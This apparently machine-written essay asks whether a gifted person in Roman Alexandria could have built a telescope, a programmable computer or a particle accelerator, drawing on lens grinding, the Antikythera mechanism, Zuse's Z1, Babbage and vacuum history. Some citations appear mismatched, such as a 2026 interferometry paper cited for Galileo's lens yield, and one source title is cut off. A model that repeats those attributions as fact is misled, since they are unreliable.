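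The Visby lenses would make poor telescope objectives. Scandinavian Archaeology's *The Visby Lenses* gives the largest as 50 mm wide and 32 mm thick, and a lens that thick for its width has a focal length of only a few centimetres. All of them also have slightly wavy surfaces. Their makers had mastered a more difficult shape than a telescope requires, but a telescope needs a much flatter curve and a smoother surface.

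Getting clear glass was probably less of an obstacle than it seems. Roman workshops were selling colourless vessels by 100 CE, although Gresham College says that transparent glass was difficult to make until the Middle Ages. Roman glassmakers used natron, a natural soda from Egypt, and Alexandria was close to the source. Willach thinks that Venetian glass improved in the late thirteenth century because Venetians began to use natron, though historians of glass generally think they used soda from burnt plants. A tint does not matter much either, since the spectacle-makers of Nuremberg cut their lenses from greenish window glass.

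People studied refraction, the bending of light between materials, long before the telescope existed. Ptolemy tabulated it for air, water and glass in steps of ten degrees. For light that enters glass at 10 degrees, he gives 7 degrees inside. Ibn Sahl, a mathematician in Baghdad, had the correct law by about 984 and used it to design lenses that would bring light to a perfect focus. Neither man's work led to a telescope. Europeans published the law only in 1637, so Lipperhey and Galileo built their telescopes without it.

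They could do so because light meets a shallow lens at small angles, where the angle inside the glass is simply about two-thirds of the angle outside. For a lens that is flat on one side and curved with radius R on the other, this gives

f = R/(n − 1),

where n is the refractive index, a measure of how strongly a material bends light. Glass has an index of about 1.5, so f is about 2R, and even Ptolemy's rough figures come fairly close to this.

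The main change between the Roman period and 1608 was in how people made lenses. According to Willach, craftsmen in antiquity and the early Middle Ages ground crystals against a flat rotating stone, which left the surface too steep towards the rim. This method could still produce a weak lens with a regular centre. A reliquary from the 1220s at Halberstadt in Germany has round crystal windows 5 to 6 cm wide, and the middle of one has a focal length of about 25 cm. Willach ground a copy of this window in the same way and found that a long-sighted person could read through the middle. He thinks monks discovered reading glasses by accident while polishing such windows.

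Venetian trade rules from 1300 mention eyeglasses. Spectacle-makers cut the first glass lenses from blown globes, using the globe's outer surface as the curved side. Gravity pulls a blown globe out of round, so these lenses focused differently in different directions and were useless as the front lens of a telescope. Late in the fifteenth century, Nuremberg craftsmen began to grind the curve in a hollow metal mould. Most of their lenses were still bad, but a few were good enough for a telescope.

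Someone in Alexandria could easily have obtained a mould, a disc of glass and some grit. The mould doesn't have to be perfect. When someone rubs two surfaces together in every direction, the high spots wear away until both surfaces are nearly spherical, because only spherical or flat surfaces stay in contact whichever way they slide. A lens can therefore end up more accurate than the tools used to make it, unlike a pump cylinder, which needs an accurate machine to bore it.

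### A route from Alexandria

How might the native have got from there to a telescope? One possible route has five steps.

1. Work out what lenses do. Seneca had written in the 60s CE that a glass globe full of water makes small letters look larger. With a half-round block of glass and a bronze disc marked in degrees, the native could measure refraction in an afternoon. The geometry of two convex lenses then follows from the small-angle rule. An ordinary person would be unlikely to discover this arrangement by playing with lenses, because, as *The invention of the telescope* notes, it has no obvious effect unless the eyepiece is in exactly the right place.

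2. Make a crude version. A water-filled globe 20 cm wide brings light to a focus about 20 cm from its centre. With a crystal bead of 4 cm focal length as an eyepiece, it would magnify five times. The view would be poor, because blown globes are not round, but a distant lighthouse would look larger. A few days' work would show that the idea was worth pursuing.

3. Grind the objective. A bronze dish with a radius of 25 cm would give a glass lens, flat on one side, a focal length of about 50 cm. The native would rub discs about 3 cm wide against it with sand and then finer and finer emery, and polish them. Polishing can spoil a good shape. *The First Telescope* quotes the Italian lens-maker Evangelista Torricelli, who warned in 1643 against polishing a lens on the tool that ground it, because the edge then polishes long before the middle.

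4. Test every lens. This takes minutes. The native could look at a distant lamp through the lens and eyepiece and cover different parts of the objective to see which of them spoil the image. Someone who understood that all the rays should meet at one point would probably think of this quickly, and it leads straight to the aperture stop.

5. Make the eyepiece, with a focal length of 5 cm. This is easier, because the light passes through very little of it. In one of Galileo's telescopes, Zik and Hon found that the eyepiece was badly distorted over its full 11 mm but excellent over the central 1.8 mm that mattered.

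The finished instrument would magnify ten times. With a 1 cm opening, it could show details as small as about 14 arcseconds, four times finer than the naked eye can see. That is enough to see Jupiter's moons and the crescent of Venus.

The third step would take the most trials. About one in eleven of the lenses in Willach's sample was good enough. With the same success rate, the native would have a 94 percent chance of getting at least one good lens out of 30. At three days per lens, one grinder would need three months to make them. The native's success rate might be far worse at first, since the Nuremberg method had been in use for decades before anyone made those lenses.

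| Share of lenses good enough | Average number needed | Working time for one grinder, at three days each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 11 | About a month |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | Under two years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About eight years |

Even the last row fits within a working life, and four grinders would need only two years. The calculation also assumes that nobody learns from failures. Galileo's success rate was low too. *Characterization of the stabilized nulling interferometry testbed PERSÉE* (2026) reports that he found only a few of 60 lenses usable, because of uneven glass and crude polishing.

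### A mirror instead

A concave mirror also brings parallel rays together, so it can replace the objective lens. This might have appealed to an Alexandrian, because the Greeks understood mirrors much better than lenses. Around 200 BCE, Diocles proved that a parabolic mirror focuses sunlight to a point. Roman craftsmen made mirrors from high-tin bronze, which takes a bright polish. Unlike the glass in a lens, the metal doesn't have to be clear or uniform inside, and a mirror adds no coloured fringes.

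The drawback of a mirror is that its surface must be four times as accurate as a lens's, because an error in its tilt misdirects light by twice the angle of the error, compared with half the angle for a lens. Scholars in sixteenth-century Italy and England didn't know this. According to Van Helden and colleagues, these scholars pursued large mirrors and lenses because the optical theory of the time linked magnification to width. This led them away from the small opening that worked.

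Isaac Newton did build a small telescope in 1668 with a bronze mirror only about 3 cm across, and it magnified more than 30 times. The native would also have needed a way to find errors in the mirror too small to see, such as the test Léon Foucault described in 1858. The maker puts a lamp behind a pinhole near the mirror's centre of curvature and moves a blade across the point where the reflected light comes together. Bumps and hollows then show up as shadows on the mirror. Roman workshops had everything this test requires, so here too they lacked only the idea.

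A mirror telescope would probably have been harder to make, but it would have been a useful second choice if the available glass was too uneven for lenses.

### How much was only an idea?

The telescope's lag is about 80 years if we count from the first good mould-ground lenses, and at least fifteen centuries if we count from the arrival of clear glass, bronze and emery. Which figure to use depends on whether grinding a lens in a mould counts as a means or an idea. For the native it was mostly an idea, since the mould was easy to make, although using it well would have taken practice.

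The ideas were hard. Roger Bacon in the thirteenth century and della Porta in the sixteenth both studied lenses closely but did not produce a working telescope. Kepler explained in 1611 how two convex lenses could form one, but a historian quoted in *Francesco Fontana and his "astronomical" Telescope* (2017) says he may never have thought of building it. The Neapolitan scholar Fabio Colonna had written to Galileo, yet *On the Alleged Use of Keplerian Telescopes in Naples in the* (2021) finds that twelve years later he still did not understand the arrangement. All these people were clever, and some had better lenses than anyone in Roman Alexandria. Their failures suggest that the native would have needed to be unusually clever, as we assume the native is.

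Galileo is a better guide to what an exceptional person can add. In August 1609 he showed a telescope in Venice that magnified nine times and was about 60 cm long. Zik and Hon calculate that it must have had an objective of about 66 cm focal length, normal for spectacles, and an eyepiece of about 7 cm, far stronger than normal. Craftsmen thought the concave lens only sharpened the image, so they would have told him to keep a standard eyepiece and find a weaker objective, which would have made the tube 1.6 metres long. Zik and Hon infer that Galileo had a theory of how the two lenses work together. He may just have tried stronger and stronger eyepieces, but by December he had reached a magnification of 20 times, while most other makers were far behind.

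Galileo could buy his first lenses, though. By 1608 Europe had hundreds of spectacle-makers, and someone who wanted a good objective could search through many lenses that other people had already paid for. Alexandria had no such trade, so the native would have had to make or commission every lens. This would have made the project slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Selling the failed lenses might even have paid for the rest, because a lens that is useless in a telescope can still help an ageing scribe to read.

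The uniformity of the glass is harder to judge. In a disc 3 mm thick, the refractive index could vary by only about 0.0002 across the centimetre in use. Streaks from the furnace could easily cause more variation than that, and a vessel can look clear and still be far less uniform. Rock crystal is usually much more uniform, and Roman gem-cutters knew how to work it. The Dutch government ordered binoculars with rock-crystal lenses from Lipperhey, so the material was good enough for a low-powered telescope.

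The telescope seems to have been held back mainly by the lack of the idea. A much more intelligent person in Alexandria could probably have made one that magnified eight or ten times within several years, using materials available in the city. One that magnified 20 times would have been less certain, because its main lens would have needed a flatter curve and a larger area of good quality. If this is right, the claims "not in one lifetime" and "no sooner than it happened" are both wrong for the telescope. Willach ground a copy of the Halberstadt disc in the ancient way and used it for reading. Someone could test this conclusion directly by covering the copy's rim, putting a strong eyepiece behind it and pointing it at Jupiter.

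## The computer

Whether the lone native could have built a computer depends on what counts as one. The ancient world already had a machine that performed a fixed calculation. The native might have been able to build a small programmable machine, whose user can change what it calculates, but almost certainly could not have built an electronic computer, at least within one lifetime.

### A calculator in bronze

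The Antikythera mechanism, the geared device from the Greek shipwreck, could do only the calculations its maker had built into it. About a third of it survives, in 82 fragments (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021, *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*). The user probably turned a knob to move the date forward. Pointers on the front then showed the positions in the zodiac of the Sun, the Moon and, most likely, the five planets known at the time. A dial on the back counted 223 lunar months, the period after which eclipses repeat in nearly the same pattern. Symbols on the dial gave the type and time of each expected eclipse (Freeth, 2014, *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine*).

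The arithmetic depends on the numbers of teeth. The Moon goes round the zodiac 254 times in almost exactly 19 years, so its pointer has to turn 254/19 times for each turn of the Sun's. When a gear with 64 teeth drives one with 38, the smaller gear turns 64/38 times as fast. Wright (2025), in *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, gives the basic gear train for the Moon:

64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 × 32/32 = 254/19 ≈ 13.37.

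The last pair of gears only reverses the direction. The maker also linked two gears with a pin that slides in a slot, so the pointer speeds up and slows down over the month as the Moon does.

The gear ratio depends only on the number of teeth, so it stays right over many turns even if the teeth are uneven. At any given moment, though, uneven teeth can put a pointer ahead or behind. Mike Edmunds, an astronomer, measured the teeth in X-ray scans and found typical errors of 4 to 8 percent of the spacing between neighbouring teeth. In *Before & After the Antikythera Mechanism*, he estimates that the month pointer would have been about two days out on average and the eclipse pointer about five. The Moon pointer could have been wrong by 20 degrees at some point in the year. He suggests that the device was more for display than for accurate calculation.

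The Antikythera mechanism may not have turned freely. Szigety and Arenas (2025), in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, simulated its gears with the errors that Edmunds measured, and the gears jammed in 90 percent of 30 trials, often after about four months on the Sun's dial. Either the mechanism never worked, or its teeth were originally more even than the scans suggest. Szigety and Arenas favour the second explanation, since two thousand years of corrosion could have deformed the gears. Another reason to favour it is that people probably wouldn't have paid for additions to a calculator that jammed, and Wright finds signs in his paper that people altered the instrument twice. These include a clumsy gear train that looks like an extension of a simpler one, and two similar wheel assemblies with quite different mountings.

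The mechanism shows that ancient metalworkers could cut a bronze gear with 223 teeth, each about a millimetre high, and fit it into a train with many others. It was probably not unique. Edmunds lists ancient references to such devices spanning some 600 years, so the native might well have found a workshop that could make them. *Think Twice* asks why nobody built anything as complex for another 1,400 years. Edmunds considers religious disapproval of astrology as a reason, but thinks people may simply have neglected the possibilities. Since the materials and skills were available for so long, a lack of them is unlikely to explain the gap.

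A more intelligent maker could have improved the design straight away. Wright shows that two gear pairs could have replaced the four in the basic Moon train, and four could have replaced the six that drove the back dials. His versions would have had fewer parts and less friction, and would have required no better tools.

### Why digital machines need definite states

Edmunds suggests that uneven gears may also explain why the Romans had no mechanical calculator for accounts or land surveys. A sum of money that is off by a few percent is useless. A calculator would have needed what he calls "discreteness", with parts that click from one whole number to the next. Ancient hodometers, which measured the distance a cart travelled, already had this. In some, a pin on one wheel pushed the next wheel forward one tooth per turn. An adding machine can carry a ten in the same way, though the one Blaise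 Pascal built in the 1640s used a different carrying mechanism.

Clicking matters even more when a machine uses its own results in further calculations. Suppose a sliding rod stands for 1 if it moves 5 mm and for 0 if it stays still, and that looseness in each joint reduces the movement by 8 percent. After one joint the rod moves 4.6 mm, which is still clearly a 1. After nine joints it moves less than 2.4 mm, which is closer to 0.

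A digital machine avoids this by restoring the signal to a definite state at each stage. *The Design Principles of Konrad Zuse's Mechanical Computers* (Rojas, 2016) describes how the German engineer did this in the 1930s with what he called a mechanical relay. If the signal moves one plate far enough, that plate couples a second plate to a third. A crank then pushes the second plate through its full step. The third plate moves the whole distance too, because its push comes from the crank rather than from the weakened signal. Later in the cycle, the crank returns all the plates to their starting positions.

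Restoration removes small errors but not outright failures, such as a plate that sticks. If each operation goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n operations all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 0.1 percent chance of error, 1,000 operations succeed only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

of the time, and 10,000 operations succeed about once in 22,000 attempts.

A clever operator could greatly reduce this problem without better parts. They could divide the 1,000 operations into ten blocks of 100, run each block twice, and write down the result only when both runs agree. Both runs of a block are right about 82 percent of the time. If two faulty runs hardly ever give the same wrong answer, the whole job takes about 2,400 operations on average. Repeating all 1,000 operations as a single block until two runs agreed would take nearly 15,000. So the native could have used quite unreliable parts, provided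 the machine didn't jam or break too often to be kept running.

### From Tinkertoy to sheet metal

In 1978 Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman, part of a group of MIT students, designed a computer made of Tinkertoy, a children's construction set of wooden rods and wheels. It had about 10,000 wooden parts, plus fishing line and brass fasteners, and it never lost at noughts and crosses, according to a letter from Hillis in the Computer History Museum's *Original Tinkertoy Computer*. Kelly claims on The Technium that the Greeks could have built this computer if they had thought of it, though it would have been no use to them.

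He is probably right about the woodwork. At ten minutes a part, one carpenter could make 10,000 parts in less than six months. The design looks like a bigger obstacle, because Hillis used an electronic computer to analyse the game and work out how to connect the machine's 140 logic gates, the units that combine signals. But the game is small. The human moves first, and the machine always gives the same reply to the same position, so the designer has to plan for at most

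9 + 9×7 + 9×7×5 + 9×7×5×3 = 1,332

sequences of human moves. Many of these lead to the same position or to a game that is already over. A patient person could work through them on papyrus in a few weeks, though laying out the gates would take longer.

The trouble with Kelly's example is that the Tinkertoy computer isn't programmable. Like the Antikythera mechanism, it does only one thing, and the first version did that unreliably. Computer History Museum's *Tinkertoy Computer* explains that its fishing line tended to loosen and slip. A second version worked much better, but Hillis and his friends also had an idea that no Greek had, the universal machine, which can carry out any calculation that any other machine can, given the right instructions and enough memory. In an interview with Web of Stories, Hillis says that once they understood universal machines, they realised they could make a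 computer out of anything. Alan Turing described a universal machine in 1936, using only logic. The native would have needed no equipment to arrive at the idea, though it took logicians more than two thousand years.

Alexandria did have a simple kind of programming. Hero described a small mobile stage driven by a falling weight that pulled a cord from its axle. The operator could change the stage's movements by winding the cord differently round pegs on the axle. But the stage could only go through a fixed series of movements, and could not calculate or respond to a result.

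The English mathematician Charles Babbage tried to build much more capable machines in the nineteenth century. He designed his difference engines to produce mathematical tables by addition alone. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7. Each gap is 2 more than the last, so the next gap is 9 and the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. A machine with enough columns of number wheels can continue such a table until the numbers no longer fit on its wheels, and can do the same for more complicated formulas.

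Babbage's first engine needed about 25,000 parts, and his engineer, Joseph Clement, had finished roughly 12,000 when the two fell out over money in 1833. The British government had spent £17,470 on the project by the time it paid Clement's last bill in 1834, more than twenty times the price of a steam locomotive. Babbage went on to design the Analytical Engine, a programmable machine that would read instructions from punched cards and use earlier results to determine its next step, but he built only a small part of it.

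Many historians blamed the standard of engineering at the time. To test this, the Science Museum in London built Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage had designed in the 1840s. Swade, who led the project, describes it in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*. His colleagues measured surviving parts made by Clement and found that Clement could repeat a dimension to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch (about 0.04 to 0.05 mm). The museum used modern machines to make its parts, but only to a precision that Babbage's contemporaries could have reached. The engine jammed for months, and fitters had to adjust many parts by hand, especially in the mechanism that carries tens. In November 1991 it correctly calculated the first 100 values in a table of seventh powers.

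The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that Babbage did not fail for lack of precision, and that politics, money and personalities mattered as much as technology. That seems right, but the museum's engine is weaker evidence about labour, because computer-controlled machines made the many repeated parts. The project showed that Clement could have made each part accurately enough, but not that he could have made all of them at a price anyone would pay.

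Labour was also the native's main problem. The teeth of the Antikythera mechanism are roughly 1.5 to 2 mm apart, so the 4 percent error the simulation could tolerate is about 0.06 to 0.08 mm. Tooth positions aren't quite comparable to the sizes of parts, but the best ancient work was apparently not hopelessly far from Clement's. The gap between the mechanism's 30 or so surviving gears and several thousand matching parts is much greater. A cruder engine might have been enough, though. Swade mentions that a Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, completed a working difference engine with a wooden frame in 1843, using simple hand tools and a primitive lathe.

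The best test case for a programmable mechanical machine is the Z1, which Zuse built in his parents' living room between 1936 and 1938, largely from sheet metal that he and his friends cut by hand. It was binary, with a plate that represented 1 if it moved and 0 if it didn't, and it read its instructions from holes in discarded film. Rojas estimates in *The Z1* (2014) that it had about 6,000 gates. It could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and store 16 numbers, but the result of a calculation could not change which instruction came next.

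The Z1 never ran reliably for long. Zuse built a replica in the 1980s with better machining, but it failed at its inauguration and took months to repair. Rojas blames steel plates that bend under stress and thin vertical rods that could topple over. The memory was simpler and worked well enough for Zuse to reuse its design in a later computer. This suggests the idea was sound and the difficulty was getting thousands of moving parts to work together.

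Alexandria had no supply of thin steel sheet, but bronze would have worked. Bronze is a little over half as stiff as steel, and a plate's resistance to bending rises with the cube of its thickness, so a bronze plate about a fifth thicker would bend no more than a steel one. If a copy of the Z1 needed 30,000 parts at two hours each, making them would take 60,000 hours, or a year's work for twenty craftsmen. A governor could have afforded that. The native's machine would have been at least as unreliable as Zuse's, because Zuse had a better supply of uniform metal.

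The native could more plausibly have built a much smaller machine. A few dozen gears or a few hundred plates would probably have been enough for a reliable adding machine, and perhaps for a programmable one that followed a short list of instructions. For machines of that size, the lack of ideas seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the lack of means to build them.

### The chain behind a transistor

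The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, in which electrons cross an empty space inside a sealed glass bulb. Nobody in Alexandria could have produced that vacuum. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished for the US Army in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and consumed about 150 kilowatts. A labourer can keep up about 75 watts, so ENIAC would have needed 2,000 people turning generators, even if the generators wasted nothing.

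Transistors need far less power. In a transistor, a small electrical signal controls a larger current from a separate supply, which restores the signal, as Zuse's relay did with plates. But transistors depend on extremely pure materials. Replacing one in every 50 million atoms in a pure silicon crystal with phosphorus gives it about 100,000 times as many free electrons at room temperature. Manufacturers add such atoms in carefully chosen amounts, so unwanted ones have to be much rarer, at a few parts per billion or less. At one part per billion, a gram of silicon contains a billionth of a gram of impurity, which no Roman scale could have detected.

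William Pfann, a metallurgist at Bell Labs, solved the problem for germanium, the material of the early transistors, with a method called zone refining. A heater moves slowly along a bar of germanium, melting a narrow band as it goes. Many impurities dissolve more easily in the liquid than in the solid, so the germanium that refreezes behind the heater is purer, and the molten band carries the impurities toward the far end. If the freezing solid keeps only a tenth of an impurity, each pass makes the start of the bar up to ten times purer. After several passes, Pfann's germanium had fewer than about one impurity atom in ten billion.

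Germanium melts at a lower temperature than copper, so the method seems almost simple enough for a Roman furnace. But the native would have had no germanium, which chemists discovered only in 1886, and no electrical instruments to check whether the bar was getting purer. Silicon is common in sand but difficult to extract. The table lists some of the discoveries that preceded the transistor.

| Discovery | Who made it | What they needed first |
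|---|---|---|
| A steady electric current | Alessandro Volta, 1800 | Two metals and a salty liquid |
| A current moves a magnet | Hans Christian Ørsted, 1820 | A battery and a magnetic needle |
| Silicon as an element | Jöns Jacob Berzelius, 1824 | Potassium metal, which Humphry Davy first obtained with a large battery |
| Some materials conduct better when hot | Michael Faraday, 1833 | A battery and a way to detect weak currents |
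| The electron | J. J. Thomson, 1897 | High voltage and a tube with most of the air pumped out |
| Traces of impurity control how silicon conducts | Russell Ohl and colleagues, around 1940 | Very pure silicon and sensitive meters |

Nobody in 100 CE could have deduced any of the physics behind the computer from what people had already observed. Romans knew that rubbed amber attracts straw and that lodestone attracts iron, but many theories would have fitted those facts, and neither fact gave any reason to study silicon. Somebody had to produce an electric current and see what it did.

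The battery is an exception because the native could have found it by trial. A stack of copper and iron discs, separated by cloth soaked in vinegar, produces a current. Two different metals that touch each other and the tongue give a sour taste that neither gives alone, which could have been a clue. With a battery, a coil of wire around a piece of soft iron becomes an electromagnet. Galena, a lead ore that Egyptians ground up for eye paint, can let current pass more easily in one direction than the other when a fine wire touches it. Someone who discovered the battery in Alexandria could have learned a great deal about electricity with local materials.

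They might even have built a computer with electrical relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. Zuse turned to telephone relays after the Z1, and his Z3 was working by 1941. But relays have moving parts too, and the Z3 took a few seconds to multiply two numbers.

The transistor arrived in 1947, 147 years after Volta's battery. To make the same progress in a forty-year working life, the native would have had to work nearly four times as fast as all the physicists and chemists of those years together, while also making up for weaker chemistry and metalworking at the start. A better mind could have skipped many wrong theories and perhaps made several of these discoveries within a decade, but it would still have had to build each instrument before making the next discovery, and train the people who built it. It is therefore reasonable to claim that the native could not have produced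 an electronic computer in one lifetime, but not that the computer could have come no sooner than it did. An Alexandrian school with a battery in 110 CE would have had more than eighteen centuries to beat the historical date.

### Speed, and who would have paid

Even a perfectly working hand-cranked computer would have brought few of the benefits of an electronic one. Zuse's replica of the Z1 ran at no more than one cycle per second, and Rojas reports that a multiplication took about 20 seconds. At that speed, a machine cranked ten hours a day for forty years could do 26 million multiplications. ENIAC, at about 350 a second, could do the same number in 21 hours, and an ordinary laptop, at ten billion a second, in about three thousandths of a second.

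Almost everything people now value in computers depends on that speed. The Z1 would take over 6,000 years to do what a laptop does in one second. Weather forecasts, searches through large collections of text and simulations of materials take enormous numbers of steps. So do the approximate methods that would have let the native predict how a new kind of glass behaves.

Instead of building a programmable machine, the native could have written instructions for people. If a clerk with an abacus needs a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, three clerks match the Z1 and 100 clerks are more than thirty times as fast. Unlike the Z1, clerks can also follow an instruction such as "if the result is negative, go back to step four". In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, organised dozens of people with little mathematical training to calculate huge tables by the method of differences,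 using only addition and subtraction. The native could have done this in Alexandria once someone agreed to pay the clerks.

This makes it hard to see who would have paid for the machine. Edmunds notes that Roman accounting and surveying required a huge amount of calculation, but cheap labour with an abacus would have reduced the incentive to mechanise it. On the figures above, a copy of the Z1 would take twenty years of skilled labour to build and would do the work of three clerks. One person would have to run it, so it would save the wages of two. If it never broke down and craftsmen earned no more than clerks, it would take ten years to recover the cost of the labour, not counting the bronze.

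Babbage had a better case for public money because printed tables were full of mistakes. Swade cites a count of 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes. Babbage's engine was supposed to stamp its results directly into a printing plate, so that nobody could miscopy them. In Alexandria, scribes would have copied the results by hand and introduced new errors. A rich Alexandrian might have paid for a machine to impress guests or cast horoscopes, but the native could have ordered a better version of the Antikythera mechanism for those purposes.

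## The particle accelerator

A particle accelerator uses electric forces to speed up charged particles, usually so physicists can fire them at a target and study what comes out. Like the transistor, it followed a long series of electrical discoveries. It also needs a very good vacuum, though the lone native could have made more progress towards producing one than one might expect.

### What an accelerator needs

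Every accelerator has a source of charged particles, an electric field to speed them up, a nearly airless tube, a way to steer them, and a detector that shows where the particles went or what they hit. The simplest example is the cathode-ray tube, a sealed glass bulb with two metal plates inside. A high voltage between the plates drives electrons away from the negative one, the cathode. Some fly past the other plate and hit the glass, which glows green. A magnet held beside the tube bends the beam and moves the glow.

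An electron or a proton gains one electronvolt (eV) of energy when it crosses a gap with one volt across it. A 20,000-volt tube can therefore give its electrons up to 20,000 eV, or 20 keV. A million electronvolts is 1 MeV, and a million MeV is 1 TeV.

The force on a particle with charge q and velocity v is

F = q(E + v × B),

where E is the electric field and B the magnetic field. The electric part pushes along the field, so it can add speed. The magnetic part always pushes at right angles to the motion, so it turns the particle without speeding it up. According to *RF Applications* (2026), a magnetic field of 1 tesla turns a particle moving at almost the speed of light as strongly as an electric field of about 300 million volts per metre would. Engineers can build magnets that strong but cannot maintain such an electric field, so they usually steer with magnets.

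### From Cambridge to CERN

In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, wanted faster particles to fire at it. Nuclei repel protons because both have positive charge. Walton, in *Scintillating Days With Rutherford*, recalls that everyone at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge thought it would take millions of volts to get a proton in. In 1928 George Gamow used the new quantum mechanics to show that particles can sometimes pass through a barrier they lack the energy to get over. According to CERN Courier's *Cockcroft's subatomic legacy*, John Cockcroft realised that a proton with 300 keV of energy might be able to enter a boron nucleus, and that even less might be enough for lithium.

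Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a circuit from capacitors, which store charge, and rectifiers, which let current flow only one way. National Museums Scotland's *Cockcroft-Walton generator* explains that it turned an alternating voltage into a steady one four times as high. The surviving apparatus is 4.5 metres tall, according to Science Museum Group's *Cockroft and Walton's Accelerator*. On 14 April 1932 Walton fired protons at lithium and, using a microscope in a small hut under the tube, saw flashes from nuclei that had split in two. CERN Courier puts the first beam at 280 keV, while *Introduction to Particle Accelerators and their Limitations* (2017) gives 400 keV. Later runs succeeded below 150 keV. The pair could have done the experiment at least a year earlier, but they did not trust Gamow's theory enough and rebuilt the machine for 800 keV.

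Rolf Wideröe had meanwhile found a way to use a modest voltage more than once. In the experiment that *RF Basics I & II* (2026) describes, potassium ions crossed a gap with 25,000 volts across it, coasted inside a metal tube while the voltage reversed, and then crossed a second gap, for a total of 50 keV. Ernest Lawrence read about this in California and thought of using a magnet to bend the particles round, so that they crossed the same gap again and again. In his cyclotron, a particle of mass m goes round with frequency

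f = qB/2πm.

The frequency does not depend on the particle's speed, because faster particles follow bigger circles. A voltage that alternates at this frequency therefore pushes the particle each time it crosses the gap. *Terahertz Acceleration Technology Towards Compact Light Sources* (2019) lists energies of 80 keV for Lawrence's group in 1931, using a magnet about 10 cm across, and 1.25 MeV in 1932, using one 28 cm across. The second machine had about 4,000 volts across the gap, so its protons must have crossed the gap some 300 times.

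The energy rises with the square of the radius, which encouraged Lawrence to build bigger machines. APS's *June 1931* describes one that could exceed 100 MeV, with a chamber 4.7 metres across and a 4,000-ton magnet. As particles approach the speed of light, they become harder to accelerate and fall out of step with the accelerating voltage, so later designers varied the frequency or the magnetic field during acceleration.

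The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, is a ring 27 km in circumference. Its designers planned to collide two beams of 7 TeV protons head-on. A proton gains only about half an MeV per lap, similar to what Cockcroft and Walton's whole apparatus could supply, so it needs more than 13 million laps, or about twenty minutes, to reach full energy.

Physicists want higher energies because they reveal smaller things. A telescope cannot show details that are too fine for the wavelength of light, and particles have wavelengths too, which get shorter as their momentum rises. For particles close to the speed of light, the smallest distance they can probe is roughly

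d ≈ ħc/E ≈ (2 × 10⁻⁷ eV·m)/E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, c is the speed of light and E is the energy in electronvolts. A 200 MeV beam reaches 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton. For 14 TeV the formula gives about 10⁻²⁰ metres, but each proton is a bundle of smaller particles that share its energy. The two that actually collide may have a tenth of the total, which makes the distance about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, the figure that Hossenfelder (2020), in *Really Big Experiments That Physicists Dream Of*, gives for the LHC.

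### Getting the air out

Particles that hit air molecules lose energy and change direction. In ordinary air a molecule travels about 68 billionths of a metre between collisions. As Baglin (2026), in *Vacuum in Accelerators for Mechanical & Materials Engineering*, explains, this distance, the mean free path, is inversely proportional to the pressure. To get a free path of one metre, somebody has to reduce the pressure by a factor of

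1/(68 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 15 million.

Even then, only 37 percent of molecules would cross a metre-long tube without a collision. For 90 percent to do so, the pressure would have to fall to about a tenth of that. Fast protons and electrons collide with gas less often than slow molecules do, so an accelerator would need a slightly less complete vacuum than these figures suggest.

Redhead's *History of Vacuum Devices* traces how people learned to produce a vacuum. In the 1640s Otto von Guericke, the mayor of Magdeburg, used a water pump to empty a wooden barrel, and heard air rush in through the pores of the wood. He then pumped the air from a copper sphere, which collapsed with a loud noise, but a rounder sphere held. The table gives the pressures that later pumps reached, in Torr (normal air pressure is 760 Torr), and the free path each pressure implies.

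| Pump | Lowest pressure (Torr) | Free path |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Boyle's piston pump, about 1660 | 6 | 0.009 mm |
| Francis Hauksbee's double piston pump, 1704 | 1.9 | 0.03 mm |
| John Newman's piston pump, 1851 | 0.5 | 0.1 mm |
| Heinrich Geissler's mercury pump, 1855 | 0.1 | 0.5 mm |
| William Crookes's improved Sprengel pump, about 1880 | 0.00002 | 2.6 m |
| Mercury diffusion pump, 1918 | 0.00000002 | 2.6 km |

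Geissler, a glassblower, used mercury as the piston of his vacuum pump, because a liquid fits its cylinder perfectly. In Hermann Sprengel's pump of 1865, drops of mercury fall down a narrow glass tube, trapping small packets of air between them and carrying them away. Crookes replaced the rubber connections with ground glass joints and heated the apparatus to drive gas out of its walls. The diffusion pump has no moving parts. A jet of mercury vapour sweeps the gas molecules towards a second pump, which removes them.

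Piston pumps improved by a factor of only twelve between Boyle and Newman. Redhead says the experiments of the time did not need much lower pressures. Then physicists and later lamp-makers wanted a better vacuum, and the attainable pressure fell by a factor of about a million in fifty years. So for most of the two centuries before Geissler, hardly anyone was trying to improve the vacuum (the I of the earlier division), and greater intelligence could have saved much of that time.

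In a similar delay later on, the lowest pressure anyone measured stayed at about 10⁻⁸ Torr for some thirty years because X-rays inside the gauge produced a false signal. People blamed the pumps. Engineers who made high-power vacuum tubes already understood the underlying effect, but apparently they never discussed it with the vacuum specialists.

The native could have started with a piston pump. Alexandrians had been building bronze ones for water since the third century BCE, and Guericke's first air pumps were water pumps working backwards. A good metalworker could probably have made an air pump that removed most of the air from a copper sphere. It would have been far too weak for an accelerator, but mercury can produce a better vacuum without a pump. In 1644, in an experiment probably planned by Torricelli, Vincenzio Viviani filled a glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in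 a bowl of mercury. The column dropped to about 76 cm and left an empty space above it.

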